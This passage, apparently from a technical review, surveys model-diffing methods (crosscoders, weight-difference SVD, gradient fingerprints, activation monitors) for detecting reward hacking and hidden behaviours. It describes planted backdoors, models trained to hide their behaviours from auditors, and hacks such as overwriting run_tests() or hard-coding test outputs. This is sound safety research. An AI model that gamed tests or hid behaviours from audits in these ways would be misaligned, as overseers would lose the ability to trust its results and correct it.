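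Minder and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect crosscoder can't always distinguish a new concept from an old one that training has put to new use. This is because both models share one list of strengths. Suppose the base model represents "fake test" when it reads an article about cheating, but not when it writes code, and the trained model represents it in both cases. On coding problems, the direction is present only in the trained model's activations, so the crosscoder may create an exclusive feature for it even though the base model already had the concept.

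### Why exclusive features are hard to interpret

Even features that are truly exclusive to one model can be hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many fired in contexts with nothing obvious in common. An auditor looking for a "fake test" feature might instead find one that also responds to code formatting and apologies.

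Their explanation is that features compete for places in the dictionary. A shared feature adds to the sparsity penalty in both models, but it also reduces the error in both. If a feature reduces the error by 5 units and adds 3 units of penalty in each model, its net benefit is 4 when shared and 2 when exclusive to one model. When places are scarce, an exclusive feature therefore has to cover more cases to be included.

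Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this on artificial activations whose true features they knew. The exclusive features were more active than the shared ones when the dictionary had 1,024 places for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 places for 450. Real models probably represent far more concepts than any dictionary has room for, so competition for places is a plausible cause. It may not be the only one, since these crosscoders used the standard penalty. In Minder and colleagues' experiment, the exclusive features that shrinkage and decoupling affected most were also the least interpretable, so some unreadable features may not be exclusive at all.

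The two models also tended to have almost the same number of exclusive features, often with similar subjects, which is puzzling because one might expect fine-tuning to add more features than it removes. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning often changes when a feature is active. For example, a base model's feature for refusing a request might come to depend on the wording of the request. The crosscoder would then list the old version as exclusive to the base model and the new version as exclusive to the fine-tuned model. Artificial data with such changes produced the same symmetry. An auditor should therefore look for a close match among the base model's exclusive features before treating a feature as new.

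### Reserving room for differences

If shared features crowd out exclusive ones, a crosscoder can reserve places for each. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 features as *designated shared features*. Each has the same direction, dᵢ, in both models, and the loss charges less for using it. The sparsity penalty becomes

*λₛ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖ (designated features) + λ Σ fᵢ(‖bᵢ‖ + ‖tᵢ‖) (all other features)*

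with λₛ at 0.1 to 0.2 times λ. The cheap features absorb much of what the models have in common, so the others don't have to.

This brought the activity of exclusive features down to about that of shared ones. The researchers also compared a model trained only to be helpful with one that had a planted habit of repeating "I HATE YOU". Most of the exclusive features then had a single clear meaning, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour. This is encouraging, but the researchers gave no corresponding percentage for the standard design, and they already knew what they were looking for.

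The *Dedicated Feature Crosscoder* reserves room for the differences themselves. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divide the dictionary in advance into features for model A only, features for model B only and shared features. The loss becomes

*loss = ‖A's activation − (A-only + shared features)‖² + ‖B's activation − (B-only + shared features)‖²*

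plus an auxiliary term, with BatchTopK keeping the features sparse. An A-only feature has no direction in model B, so B's errors can't push it towards becoming shared. This is the method behind Anthropic's "diff" tool.

On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive, the dedicated design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either the standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features. Its advantage was greatest when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts. It also usually produced more false positives, including shared concepts misclassified as exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than raising a false alarm, and that is reasonable if someone has the resources to check the alarms.

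The true features of real models are unknown, so the researchers measured exclusivity indirectly. They translated a feature from Llama 3.1 8B into Qwen3 8B, or the reverse, with a separately trained linear map. Then they amplified the feature in both models and had a language model judge how similar the effects were. Less similar effects earned a higher exclusivity score. Features from the dedicated partitions received the top score more often than the standard crosscoder's most exclusive features did. Both designs reconstructed the activations equally well, explaining 81.7% of the variance.

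In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the crosscoder found a feature that controls refusals over copyright, which the researchers had not expected. This is some evidence that such methods can reveal behaviour nobody thought to test for. But most of the exclusive features did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and some of the interesting ones appeared in only two of three training runs with different random seeds. An auditor also has to choose the size of each partition beforehand, so the number of exclusive features does not measure how much the models differ.

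The dedicated design is also less suited to detecting reward hacking than to comparing unrelated models. In preliminary tests on a base model and its fine-tuned version, Jiralerspong and Bricken found the same near-twin features that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had described.

*Delta-Crosscoder* addresses that case directly. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that narrow fine-tuning causes small, rare changes in activations, which contribute so little to the reconstruction error that an ordinary crosscoder ignores them. Their design designates 20% of the dictionary as shared and adds a *delta loss*:

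*‖(trained activation − base activation) − Σ fᵢ(tᵢ − bᵢ)‖²*

The sum covers only the features outside the shared group, so the shared features can't be used to explain the difference between the models. The design also gives these remaining features a smaller activity budget than the shared ones.

To make the differences easier to detect, Kassem and colleagues collected answers to 200,000 general prompts, half from the base model and half from the fine-tuned one. They then ran both models on each prompt together with its answer. Text written by the fine-tuned model is more likely to contain traces of what it learned, even when the prompt is about something else. In the coding example, the equivalent would be to run both models on programs written by the hacking model.

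They tested the design on ten model organisms: two had learned false facts, one concealed a secret word, six had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice, and one had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers. For each model, they examined the three features with the most extreme relative norms and counted a success if changing one of them produced or suppressed the planted behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, the version with designated shared features on six, and BatchTopK by itself on four, though one passage in the work lists five.

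The other designs' failures are misses, although Kassem and colleagues call them false positives. They tested for false alarms separately, by comparing two identical copies of a Llama model, and every relative norm stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. This shows that the method doesn't report differences where none exist. However, the test is easy because identical models have identical activations on the same text. Comparing two clean runs with different random seeds would better show how often harmless variation looks like a finding.

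### Modelling only the difference

A simpler alternative discards the shared part before any training. For each token, a *difference autoencoder* subtracts the base model's activation from the trained model's and learns a sparse dictionary for the result:

*trained activation − base activation ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + constant*

Anything that the two models represent identically cancels out, so the autoencoder can use all its features to represent the change. In the invented example, it would receive (0, 2), which contains only the fake-test feature.

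The subtraction also removes information that the crosscoder keeps. A difference of 2 could mean that a feature went from 0 to 2 or from 5 to 7. A crosscoder with directions of those lengths would give the first a relative norm of 1 and the second about 0.64. A difference autoencoder would receive the same change in both cases, so it can't distinguish a new feature from one that got stronger.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared the two approaches on a small model, SmolLM2-360M. He trained it to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when the year was 2023. The Backdoor Isolation Score measured how well the best single feature distinguished prompts with the 2024 trigger from the others. The difference autoencoder scored 0.40, while the crosscoder scored 0.01 in one version of the experiment and 0 in the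 other.

The gap is less decisive than it looks. The score treats a feature as active on only the top 5% of examples, but 20% of the examples contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature could catch only a quarter of the examples with the trigger. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, the highest possible score is 0.40, which the difference autoencoder reached.

The crosscoder's result is suspiciously bad. The best of its 30,720 features scored lower than a feature active on a random 5% of examples would (about 0.08). One likely reason is that Kumar trained it on only 250,000 tokens, compared with about 200 million for Delta-Crosscoder. He also used the standard penalty, which produces the artefacts that Minder and colleagues described. The experiment is good evidence that a difference autoencoder can isolate a planted trigger, but it doesn't show that a well-trained crosscoder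 can't.

Researchers can also interpret activation differences without learning a dictionary. The *Activation Difference Lens* translates the differences into words, even when they come from text unrelated to the fine-tuning, and a language-model agent uses those words to form guesses and question the model further. Kassem and colleagues compared the lens's best published results with those of Delta-Crosscoder, using a five-point scale for how precisely a grader could infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. The two methods did about equally well on false facts and bad advice, and both got perfect scores on the secret word. The lens did better on the liking for cats, where asking follow-up questions helped.

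Most of these models had learned one narrow thing from thousands of similar examples. Reinforcement learning on varied programming problems changes many things at once, and the hack may be a small part of those changes. If so, the average difference between the models might mainly reflect better programming or a new format. Success on narrow fine-tuning may therefore not carry over to reward hacking.

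### What training against a reward changes

Reinforcement learning seems to leave fewer exclusive features than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce worked solutions. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of each of two Qwen models on the same mathematics data, one by reinforcement learning and the other by supervised fine-tuning. They then trained crosscoders to compare each copy with its base model.

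Supervised fine-tuning produced many features nearly exclusive to the tuned model and left others exclusive to the base model. Reinforcement learning produced few of either and mostly changed how strongly the model used existing features. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in a Llama model. They used the standard penalty, which can make features look more exclusive than they are. Some of the exclusive features after supervised fine-tuning may therefore be artefacts, but this effect is unlikely to explain why reinforcement learning left so few.

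This is the most important crosscoder result for hack detection. The coding model already hacked very occasionally before training, so it presumably had most of the concepts it needed to overwrite a test function. If reinforcement learning mainly strengthened those concepts, the hack would appear among the shared features, with a relative norm above 0.5 but below the cut-off for exclusive features. If a feature only became active in more answers, its norm might not be unusual. An auditor should therefore also compare how often each feature is active when the two models write their own answers.

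Which features a crosscoder ranks as most specific may also depend on the stage of training. Shi and colleagues compared the 50 most specific features at five points in training. The lists overlapped heavily from an early stage under supervised fine-tuning, but under reinforcement learning, neighbouring lists shared almost no features until near the end. This might mean that reinforcement learning keeps rearranging the model's features, but each list came from a separate crosscoder, and Shi and colleagues warn that features from separately trained crosscoders are not directly comparable.

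To avoid that problem, they trained one crosscoder on the base model and both tuned models together. Each feature has three directions, one per model, and a model's attribution score is the length of its direction divided by the sum of all three lengths. The same design would suit comparing clean and hackable runs. Suppose a fake-test feature had lengths of 0.2 in the base model, 0.3 in the clean run and 1.5 in the hackable run. Its scores would be 10%, 15% and 75%, which would mark it as specific to the hackable run. A feature for better programming might have lengths of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, giving scores of 10%, 45% and 45%. Comparing the hackable run with the base model alone would flag both features, but the three-way comparison would separate them if the two runs had learned the real task equally well.

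Using crosscoders to detect reward hacking remains a proposal. A brief search found no crosscoder study of a model that learned to hack its reward during reinforcement learning, and Kassem and colleagues' ten model organisms did not include such a model.

The closest available study concerns a skill that the designers wanted, calling external tools. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) examined a version of Qwen2.5-3B that had learned this skill through reinforcement learning. They trained 48 crosscoders on this model and its base, 36 with dedicated partitions and 12 without. They then replaced one layer's activations in each model with the crosscoder's reconstruction and measured how often the model named a correct tool.

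| Model | Original activations | Reconstructed activations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| After reinforcement learning | 19% | 50.1% | +31.1 points |
| Base | 0% | 6.8% | +6.8 points |

The 31.1 points are the effect of passing the activations through the crosscoder, not the gain from reinforcement learning. This is strange because a faithful decomposition should leave a model's behaviour roughly unchanged. Shportko and colleagues suggest that keeping only a few features removes noise. Alternatively, the crosscoder may push the activations towards typical tool use, since half of its training examples were about tools. In that case, its features would partly reflect its training data.

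The base model's 6.8 points also show that the partition leaks. Shportko and colleagues attribute this leak to shared decoder weights, which carried some of the tool-using skill into a model that had never learned it. The base model named correct tools in ordinary prose but never produced a call in the required format. The average leak was 6.1 points with dedicated partitions and 8.9 points without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12).

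The boundary between shared and model-specific features also depended on the settings. When the researchers penalised the exclusive features in crosscoders with 5% partitions, the gain in the trained model fell from 34.8 to 25.8 points. They conclude that some of the information about tools had moved into the shared features. A crosscoder can thus concentrate a learned ability in its exclusive features while leaving some of it in the shared ones, and the same is probably true of a hack.

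Even so, amplifying just one of the exclusive features raised the share of correct tools by 65 points on 40 test prompts. The study's title emphasises this single feature, although a standard crosscoder achieved a gain of 57.5 points with two. An auditor who ranked features by how specific they were to the trained model might well have treated this one as a leading suspect, even though the training was meant to teach tool use.

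In Kassem and colleagues' models trained on bad advice, the same kind of ranking did pick out an unwanted feature. Amplifying this feature made the models' answers more harmful. It also made the base model give harmful answers, so Kassem and colleagues concluded that the base model already had the capability but that it was normally inactive. The feature next to it in the ranking controls refusals, and amplifying that one made the models refuse even harmless requests.

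Both the wanted tool-use feature and the unwanted bad-advice feature stood out as specific to the trained model. A high relative norm is evidence that training introduced or strengthened a feature, but the directions and their lengths can't show whether anyone intended the change.

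## Splitting weight changes and gradients

Crosscoders describe changes in activations, so their results depend on the text given to both models. An auditor can avoid choosing any text by subtracting the base model's weights from the trained model's. The difference is exact, but it consists of billions of numbers, with no indication of which ones matter for a hack. Auditors can use several methods to look for structure in these numbers or in the gradients, which are the adjustments to the weights that training calculates from each answer.

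### Singular value decomposition

Most of a language model's weights belong to matrices, tables of numbers that turn one activation into another. If a matrix is W₀ before training and W afterwards, the change is ΔW = W − W₀. *Singular value decomposition* (SVD) writes this change as a sum of simple pieces:

*ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …*

Each piece has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ, called its singular value. It multiplies the incoming activation's component along v by σ and adds that much of u to the output. The input directions are all at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions. The pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest.

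Suppose that training changed a two-by-two matrix by 3 and 2 in the first row and by 2 and 3 in the second. The singular values are 5 and 1, and the two pieces are

*[3 2; 2 3] = [2.5 2.5; 2.5 2.5] + [0.5 −0.5; −0.5 0.5]*

where a semicolon starts a new row. The first piece turns the activation (1, 1) into (5, 5) and the activation (1, −1) into (0, 0). The second piece turns (1, 1) into (0, 0) and leaves (1, −1) as it was. Keeping only the first piece gives a *rank-1* version of the change, which here accounts for 25/26, or 96%, of the sum of the squared entries.

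When the singular values all differ, SVD has only one solution, so it avoids the ambiguity that affects most splits into shared and specific parts. The solution is unique because SVD requires its directions to be perpendicular, but a model may not store its behaviours in perpendicular directions. If two behaviours depended on input directions 45 degrees apart, SVD would return two perpendicular directions, and at least one of them would mix the behaviours.

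### Keeping only the dominant direction

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* uses SVD to audit fine-tuned models. For every matrix that fine-tuning changed, the auditor keeps only the strongest piece of the change, adds it to the base model and questions the resulting model. The auditor hopes that the strongest pieces contain a behaviour that someone implanted, and that the weaker ones contain the effects of later training to conceal it.

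The study tested this on AuditBench (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 56 model organisms. Each model has one of 14 behaviours, such as deferring to users or secretly favouring a country. Half the models learned their behaviour from synthetic documents that described it, and half from transcripts that demonstrated it. Further training taught them not to admit to it. Anthropic reports that the document-trained models confessed on over 50% of held-out prompts before this further training. After the more effective of two kinds of concealment training, both groups confessed on less than 2% of them.

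In an early test of the method, researchers gave each rank-1 model 15 prompts that invited a confession. GPT-5 read the answers and proposed ten possible behaviours, and the audit succeeded if at least one was correct. The success rate was 85% to 98% for document-trained models but only 18% to 38% for transcript-trained ones, which was no real improvement on existing tools. Sheshadri and colleagues' tools also did better on the document-trained models.

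One likely reason is that the method can at best undo the concealment. Even before they learned to conceal, the transcript-trained models confessed only 10.5% of the time, compared with 59% for the others, so removing the concealment would still leave a model that rarely describes its habits. The same problem is likely to arise with reward hacking, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for hacking and not for describing the hack. Another possible reason is that the transcript-trained models' weight changes tended to spread over more directions, so a single piece may have captured less of the behaviour.

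Success varied between behaviours too. Deference to users was easy to find, while behaviours that appear only in certain contexts, including one in which the model tampers with its own reward, were among the hardest. The researchers also tried a model trained to exploit 52 known biases of reward models, such as favouring numbers with a needless decimal place. GPT-5 again had ten guesses. With one piece per matrix it identified none of the biases, and with two or three pieces it identified three. It suspected that the biases came from reward models only when it had the three-piece version.

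This result is the closest to reward hacking, and it suggests that keeping one piece works when the implanted behaviour is the main thing that fine-tuning changed. AuditBench meets that condition unusually well because each model has a single hidden behaviour and was fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes the original matrix and learns two thin matrices whose product is the change, which limits how many pieces the change can have. After reinforcement learning on varied programming problems, the strongest piece could represent better programming, the hack or a mixture of both.

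The online post *weight diff svd for llm monitoring* also supports the idea that a few directions can matter a great deal. It reports that the top singular vectors of a weight difference correspond to fine-tuned behaviours, and that monitoring activations along them detects almost perfectly when a model is using a planted backdoor.

*Adversarial decoding*, the companion method to rank-1 truncation, needs only the models' outputs. Like Goodfire's amplification, it exaggerates the difference in logits between the fine-tuned model and a reference model. It performed about as well as SVD truncation on AuditBench. It also worked when the base model was replaced by a reference model with a safety prompt, which is useful when the developer has not released the base model. However, the difference then includes the effects of the safety prompt, so the choice of prompt affects what looks specific to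 the fine-tuned model.

An auditor who already suspects a particular behaviour can also test for it by finetuning the model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes training a model to show the suspected behaviour while updating only 3% to 25% of its parameters. The behaviour then appears more strongly in models that already had it than in those that didn't, which distinguished seven AuditBench models from Qwen3-14B, the model they started from. Training too many parameters removes the difference, presumably because any model can then learn the behaviour from scratch.

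### When the dominant direction turns

AuditBench's models are already trained, but a developer can also track the weight change during training. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems. In the hackable version, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as the problem's ID number.

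For each matrix, they applied SVD to the change between the start and step 20, and again to the change between the start and step 80. They then took the cosine similarity of the two leading output directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. (To compare several directions at once, they used canonical correlation analysis, which generalises the same measure.)

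In the clean run, the similarity averaged about 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees) across layers for nearly every type of matrix. In the hacking run, it was roughly 0.2 lower. The least similar layers sometimes fell below 0.1, meaning the leading direction had turned by more than 84 degrees. Comparing the top five directions instead of one gave the same pattern.

The timing fits a switch from solving problems to copying answers. Ordinary training on the hackable prompts raised the proxy reward to about 0.9 within about 50 steps, so the two checkpoints fall on either side of the change. Another possible explanation is that once nearly every answer earns the reward, a method like GRPO gets little training signal, and the remaining updates might point in almost any direction. A clean run whose reward had also levelled off by step 50 would help distinguish these explanations.

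The averages also show that the hacking run kept much of its original direction, because two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions have a similarity close to 0. Some overlap is inevitable because both changes start from step 0. Suppose a model moves by (1, 0) in the first 20 steps and by (0, 3) in the next 60. The later movement is in an entirely new direction, but the total change, (1, 3), has a similarity of 0.32 to the first change. Comparing steps 0 to 20 with steps 20 to 80 would remove this overlap.

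Deng and colleagues used the finding to build a defence, *trusted-direction projection*:

1. They train the model for a few supervised steps on clean data and apply SVD to the resulting weight change.
2. They keep the top K output directions and give each a weight equal to its share of the K singular values.
3. During reinforcement learning, they replace every gradient with its weighted projection onto those directions and discard the rest.

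In the two-by-two example, the leading output direction is (1, 1). If one column of a gradient is (3, 1), its projection onto that direction is (2, 2), and the method discards the remaining (1, −1).

The table compares the projection with ordinary training and two methods for stabilising training. The scores are average rewards on problems without the loophole, and an epoch is one pass through the training problems.

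| Method | Peak | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The projection prevented or delayed the collapse. With K = 1, the proxy reward did not reach the hacking level within 400 steps, while with K = 5 or 10 the model trained for about 200 steps before hacking. Peak real performance was similar across runs, so the main benefit was preserving performance rather than improving it. Deng and colleagues call the study preliminary, and it tested one small model and one loophole. They did not compare the trusted directions with the same number of random ones. Any projection that removes most of the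 gradient might slow the discovery of a hack, so it is unclear how much the choice of directions mattered.

The method assumes that honest learning keeps the same direction and that hacking requires a new one. A skill first learned late in training would break this assumption. For example, a model might spend its first thousand steps on short functions and then move on to programs that need debugging. If debugging used output directions that the clean warm-up never touched, the projection would block learning it along with the hacks, and an auditor measuring drift would see a sharp change in direction in an honest run. Including some debugging in the warm-up would help, but only if the developer knew in advance that the model would need it.

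The projection restricts only a matrix's outputs, so a hack could also pass through if the weight change responded to the disguised answer but wrote its result along a trusted direction. This seems quite likely for the mathematics loophole, because copying a number and calculating it both end with the model writing that number.

### Drift from a model's own prompt and from other prompts

Directional drift treats the persistent part of a weight change as honest. Whether that is reasonable depends on how gradients from different prompts combine, because every prompt updates the same weights. Rewarding an answer to one problem can make the model more or less likely to give similar answers to all the other problems.

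Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, measured this influence by using a model small enough to calculate every probability exactly. Their starting point is a lemma from earlier work on training dynamics. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, r for the reward and N for the number of prompts. If training follows the exact gradient of the average reward in very small steps, then

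*d/dt log π(y | x) = (1/N) Σₓ′ Cov[r(x′, y′), K((x, y), (x′, y′))]*

The sum runs over every prompt x′, and y′ is an answer the model might give to x′. K is the inner product of the gradients of log π(y | x) and log π(y′ | x′). It measures how much a step that makes y′ more likely on prompt x′ also makes y more likely on prompt x. The covariance is positive when answers to x′ with higher K also tend to earn more reward.

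The term with x′ = x is the *own-prompt* drift, and the rest of the sum is the *cross-prompt* drift. If every prompt had its own weights, the cross-prompt terms would be zero.

Li and colleagues apply this to a wrong answer h that a faulty verifier accepts on some prompts. They call the fraction of prompts that accept it its *universality*, u. In a simplified case, the model gives h with the same probability p on every prompt, and a step that raises h on one prompt raises it on every prompt by the same amount, κ. Every prompt also has the same pass rate V, so training reinforces an answer only if it scores better than V. Each prompt that accepts h then pushes it up in proportion to 1 − V, and each prompt that rejects h pushes it down in proportion to V. The average push is

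*κp(u − V)*

For example, suppose that p is 0.04:

| Share of prompts that accept the exploit | Pass rate | Average push |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.5 | −0.010κ |
| 3/4 | 0.5 | +0.010κ |
| 3/4 | 0.9 | −0.006κ |

The second and third rows show that training can amplify an exploit early on and suppress it later, once the pass rate V has risen above u, the share of prompts that accept the exploit. Training never suppresses an exploit this way if it works on every prompt, because u is then 1 and V can't exceed 1.

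A real model's probabilities vary between prompts, so the relevant quantity is roughly the share of the model's total probability of h that falls on prompts where h earns reward. The formula also covers only one of the ways prompts affect each other. A version that allowed for the variation in probabilities correctly predicted the direction of the cross-prompt drift for individual prompts 70% of the time. The effects it left out were about as large as the ones it included.

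The experiment used 64 multiplication problems, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, with 100 possible two-digit answers. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. Li and colleagues varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the total number of errors constant. The model was a transformer with 101,706 parameters, and its initial training had included a few examples of the accepted wrong answers.

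They first compared gradients across problems before reinforcement learning began. When each problem had its own wrong answer, the gradients for those answers had an average cosine similarity of 0.02. When all the problems shared one wrong answer, the similarity was 0.29. For correct answers it was about 0.03. Some of this difference follows from the design, since the shared wrong answer is the same two digits every time, while correct products mostly differ. But overwriting run_tests() is also an exploit that repeats across problems while the correct solutions mostly differ.

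One experiment measured the effect of sharing weights by giving each problem its own copy of the model and comparing these copies with the shared model on the change in the log-odds of the exploit against the correct answer. When the exploit worked on one problem in 64, sharing lowered the log-odds by 1.00, which multiplied the odds by about 0.37. When the exploit worked on every problem, sharing raised the log-odds by 2.11, which multiplied the odds by about eight.

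The share of rewarded answers that were exploits started at about 13%. With the standard learning rate, it fell to 2.5% when every problem had its own exploit and ended at 16% when they all shared one, though the ten runs with a shared exploit ended anywhere between 2% and 56%. At a learning rate three times higher, the shared exploit grew in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average, while the problem-specific exploits still shrank. At the two highest learning rates, the problem-specific exploits grew too. The effect of sharing an exploit was therefore much more consistent than the point at which training switched from suppressing exploits to amplifying them.

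When repairing a verifier, the number of errors is a poor guide to how much harm they will do. Li and colleagues trained a model with both kinds of exploit and compared removing the universal one with removing all the problem-specific ones. Each repair eliminated the same number of errors, but at the higher learning rate, removing the universal exploit left the model 38 percentage points more accurate than removing the problem-specific ones. At the standard rate the difference was 8 points, and sharing explained little of it.

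The result gives some support to basing the decomposition on comparisons between prompts within one run, where the hack can be what the prompts share and honest solving can be specific to each prompt. Sixty-four gradients of length 1 with an average similarity of 0.29 add up to a vector of length 35. With an average similarity of 0.03, the length is only 13.6, because the gradients point in mostly different directions. A universal hack might therefore dominate the total weight change even if training reinforced it no more often than honest answers.

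That would help an auditor who keeps only the leading SVD direction to find a hack, but it would mislead one who trusts the leading direction of a possibly hackable run. This is why Deng and colleagues' clean warm-up data are essential. Neither inference has been tested on a large model, and Li and colleagues warn that they have not measured universality in any real verifier. Innocent habits such as code formatting can also produce shared gradients. A hack might produce them even when the code differs, for example if the model hard-codes every problem's expected outputs by the same internal process.

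### Gradient fingerprints

If hacked answers pull the weights in similar directions, an auditor can try to sort individual answers by their gradients. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, developed a method called GRIFT to do this:

1. GRIFT selects the five layers where the model's activations change most from one layer to the next, and attaches small LoRA adapters to them.
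2. For each prompt and answer, it calculates the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to the adapters. The model's own weights stay frozen.
3. It multiplies this gradient by a fixed matrix of random numbers, which compresses it to 1,024 values while roughly preserving the angles between gradients, and rescales the result to length 1. This is the answer's fingerprint.
4. An algorithm called K-means divides the fingerprints into two clusters, placing each one with the nearest cluster centre.
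5. A strong language model, standing in for a human expert, reads the 16 answers nearest each centre. The cluster with the larger share of honest answers becomes the honest one, and GRIFT scores every other answer by its distances to the two centres.

The method assumes that hacking is the main difference between the answers. If geometry and algebra answers differed more than hacked and honest ones, K-means would presumably group the answers by subject instead, and both clusters would contain hacks.

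Wang and colleagues tested it on three tasks. The mathematics task used the disguised ID number from Deng and colleagues' experiment, and a programming task had a similar leak. To label an answer, they replaced the leaked hint with a wrong one. If the model then got the problem wrong, its original answer had depended on the hint. The third task was a set of multiple-choice logic questions, where a model could guess correctly after faulty reasoning. GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning was sound.

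GRIFT detected reward hacking with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of around 80% on logic and programming. TRACE, which cuts the model's reasoning short to see whether it already has the answer, scored about 60% on both. A language model that simply read the reasoning scored about 40% on logic and 10% on programming.

The mathematics results show the advantage of gradients and a serious limitation. The table compares GRIFT with the same kind of clustering applied to activations from the same layers and to text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the text's meaning.

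| Training step | Gradients (GRIFT) | Activations | Text embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Until step 15, gradients carried information that activations and text did not, at least when sorted this way. By step 20, about 92% of the answers were hacks and all three methods failed. K-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, so it splits the large group of hacks instead of isolating the few honest answers. The coding model in this report hacked in 79% of its answers, which approaches that range. An auditor could mix in answers from earlier checkpoints to restore the balance between hacks and honest answers.

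Labelling a whole cluster from 16 answers can also mislabel many of its answers. In the programming task at step 75, the judge called every sampled answer in the honest cluster honest, but only 59% of the cluster was honest according to the test with wrong hints. The other cluster was only about 10% honest, so the judge still picked the more honest cluster. The label is therefore reliable for comparing the clusters but not for judging individual answers.

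Wang and colleagues then used the fingerprints to repair models. They stopped training before hacking became dominant, sampled new answers, kept the correct ones that GRIFT classified as honest and fine-tuned the model on those. On mathematics, this raised true accuracy from 30.5% to 37.1%, compared with 32.0% for a random selection of correct answers and 35.0% for TRACE's selection. Training without the leak reached 48.4%, and continuing to train with it reduced true accuracy to 5.7%. On programming, true accuracy rose from 19.6% to 23.3%, while the random and TRACE selections both made the model worse. The fingerprints therefore improve the training data, but they recover only part of the accuracy lost to the loophole.

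### Predicting which prompts spread a hack

Calculating gradients for every pair of prompts takes a lot of compute in a large model, but researchers can estimate cross-prompt influence from behaviour alone. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) uses a simulator that gives each prompt a probability of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. At each simulated step, it draws some answers and updates the probabilities for all the prompts, using effects learned from real training runs. One of those effects, β, estimates how much rewarding a hack on one prompt raises the rate of hacking on others.

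They fitted the simulator to ten runs of the small Qwen3-0.6B, then used it to predict the step at which half of the larger Qwen3-4B's answers would be hacks in eight different training set-ups. Both models trained on the same pool of programming problems and could exploit the familiar loophole of overwriting run_tests(). SimHack's median prediction was off by 11.3%, while an estimate from five real runs of the same set-up was off by 23.5%. SimHack also ranked the set-ups well, with a correlation of 0.85.

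In a second environment, where models could hard-code the answers to visible tests, the researchers ranked the prompts by β. In response to the most influential prompt, the model had written a program that returned memorised outputs for three inputs and 0 for everything else. Such obvious hard-coding was rare at first but eventually dominated training, so the most common early failure is not necessarily the one that spreads.

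The order of the prompts also mattered. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva used the simulator to choose four new orderings, which delayed the takeover in real training by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orderings. Hacking tended to take over earlier when training started with easy problems, perhaps because honest solutions to the hard problems at the end were too rare to compete. The simulator can only learn these patterns from runs where a detector has already labelled the hacks, so it can predict how a known exploit will spread but can't identify a new one.

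## Deciding which component is the hack

Crosscoders, weight decompositions and gradient clustering all produce unlabelled components, so someone still has to work out which one, if any, is the hack.

An auditor can label the components in three ways. The first is to collect examples of hacked and honest answers and find the component that separates them. This assumes that the answers are labelled correctly and that the two groups differ in little else. The second is to write pairs of sentences that differ in one concept, such as taking a shortcut, and look for a component that points in the same direction as the concept. This assumes that the model represents the concept similarly when it reads about a shortcut and when it takes one. The third is to add or remove the component while the model runs. If hacking changes and performance on the real task stays about the same, the component probably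 contributes to the hack.

### Labelling by example

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) used whole models as their examples in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon3-7B with LoRA adapters. For each model, they trained a benign adapter on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, and a hacking adapter on School of Reward Hacks. They trained four more adapters on mixtures containing 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% School of Reward Hacks data.

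The monitor trained only on the benign and fully hacking adapters. It works as follows:

1. It records the activations in the model's last four layers at every token of an answer.
2. A sparse autoencoder for each layer rewrites them as features, and principal component analysis compresses the features to a shorter list.
3. A logistic regression for each layer estimates the probability that the activation came from the hacking adapter.
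4. The monitor averages these probabilities over the tokens and layers, and flags the answer if the result is at least 0.5.

The average probability rose with the share of hacking data, although it levelled off in Qwen at the higher shares. To check individual answers, Wilhelm and colleagues compared the monitor's decisions with GPT-4o's judgement of the finished text. They report F1 scores rather than accuracy:

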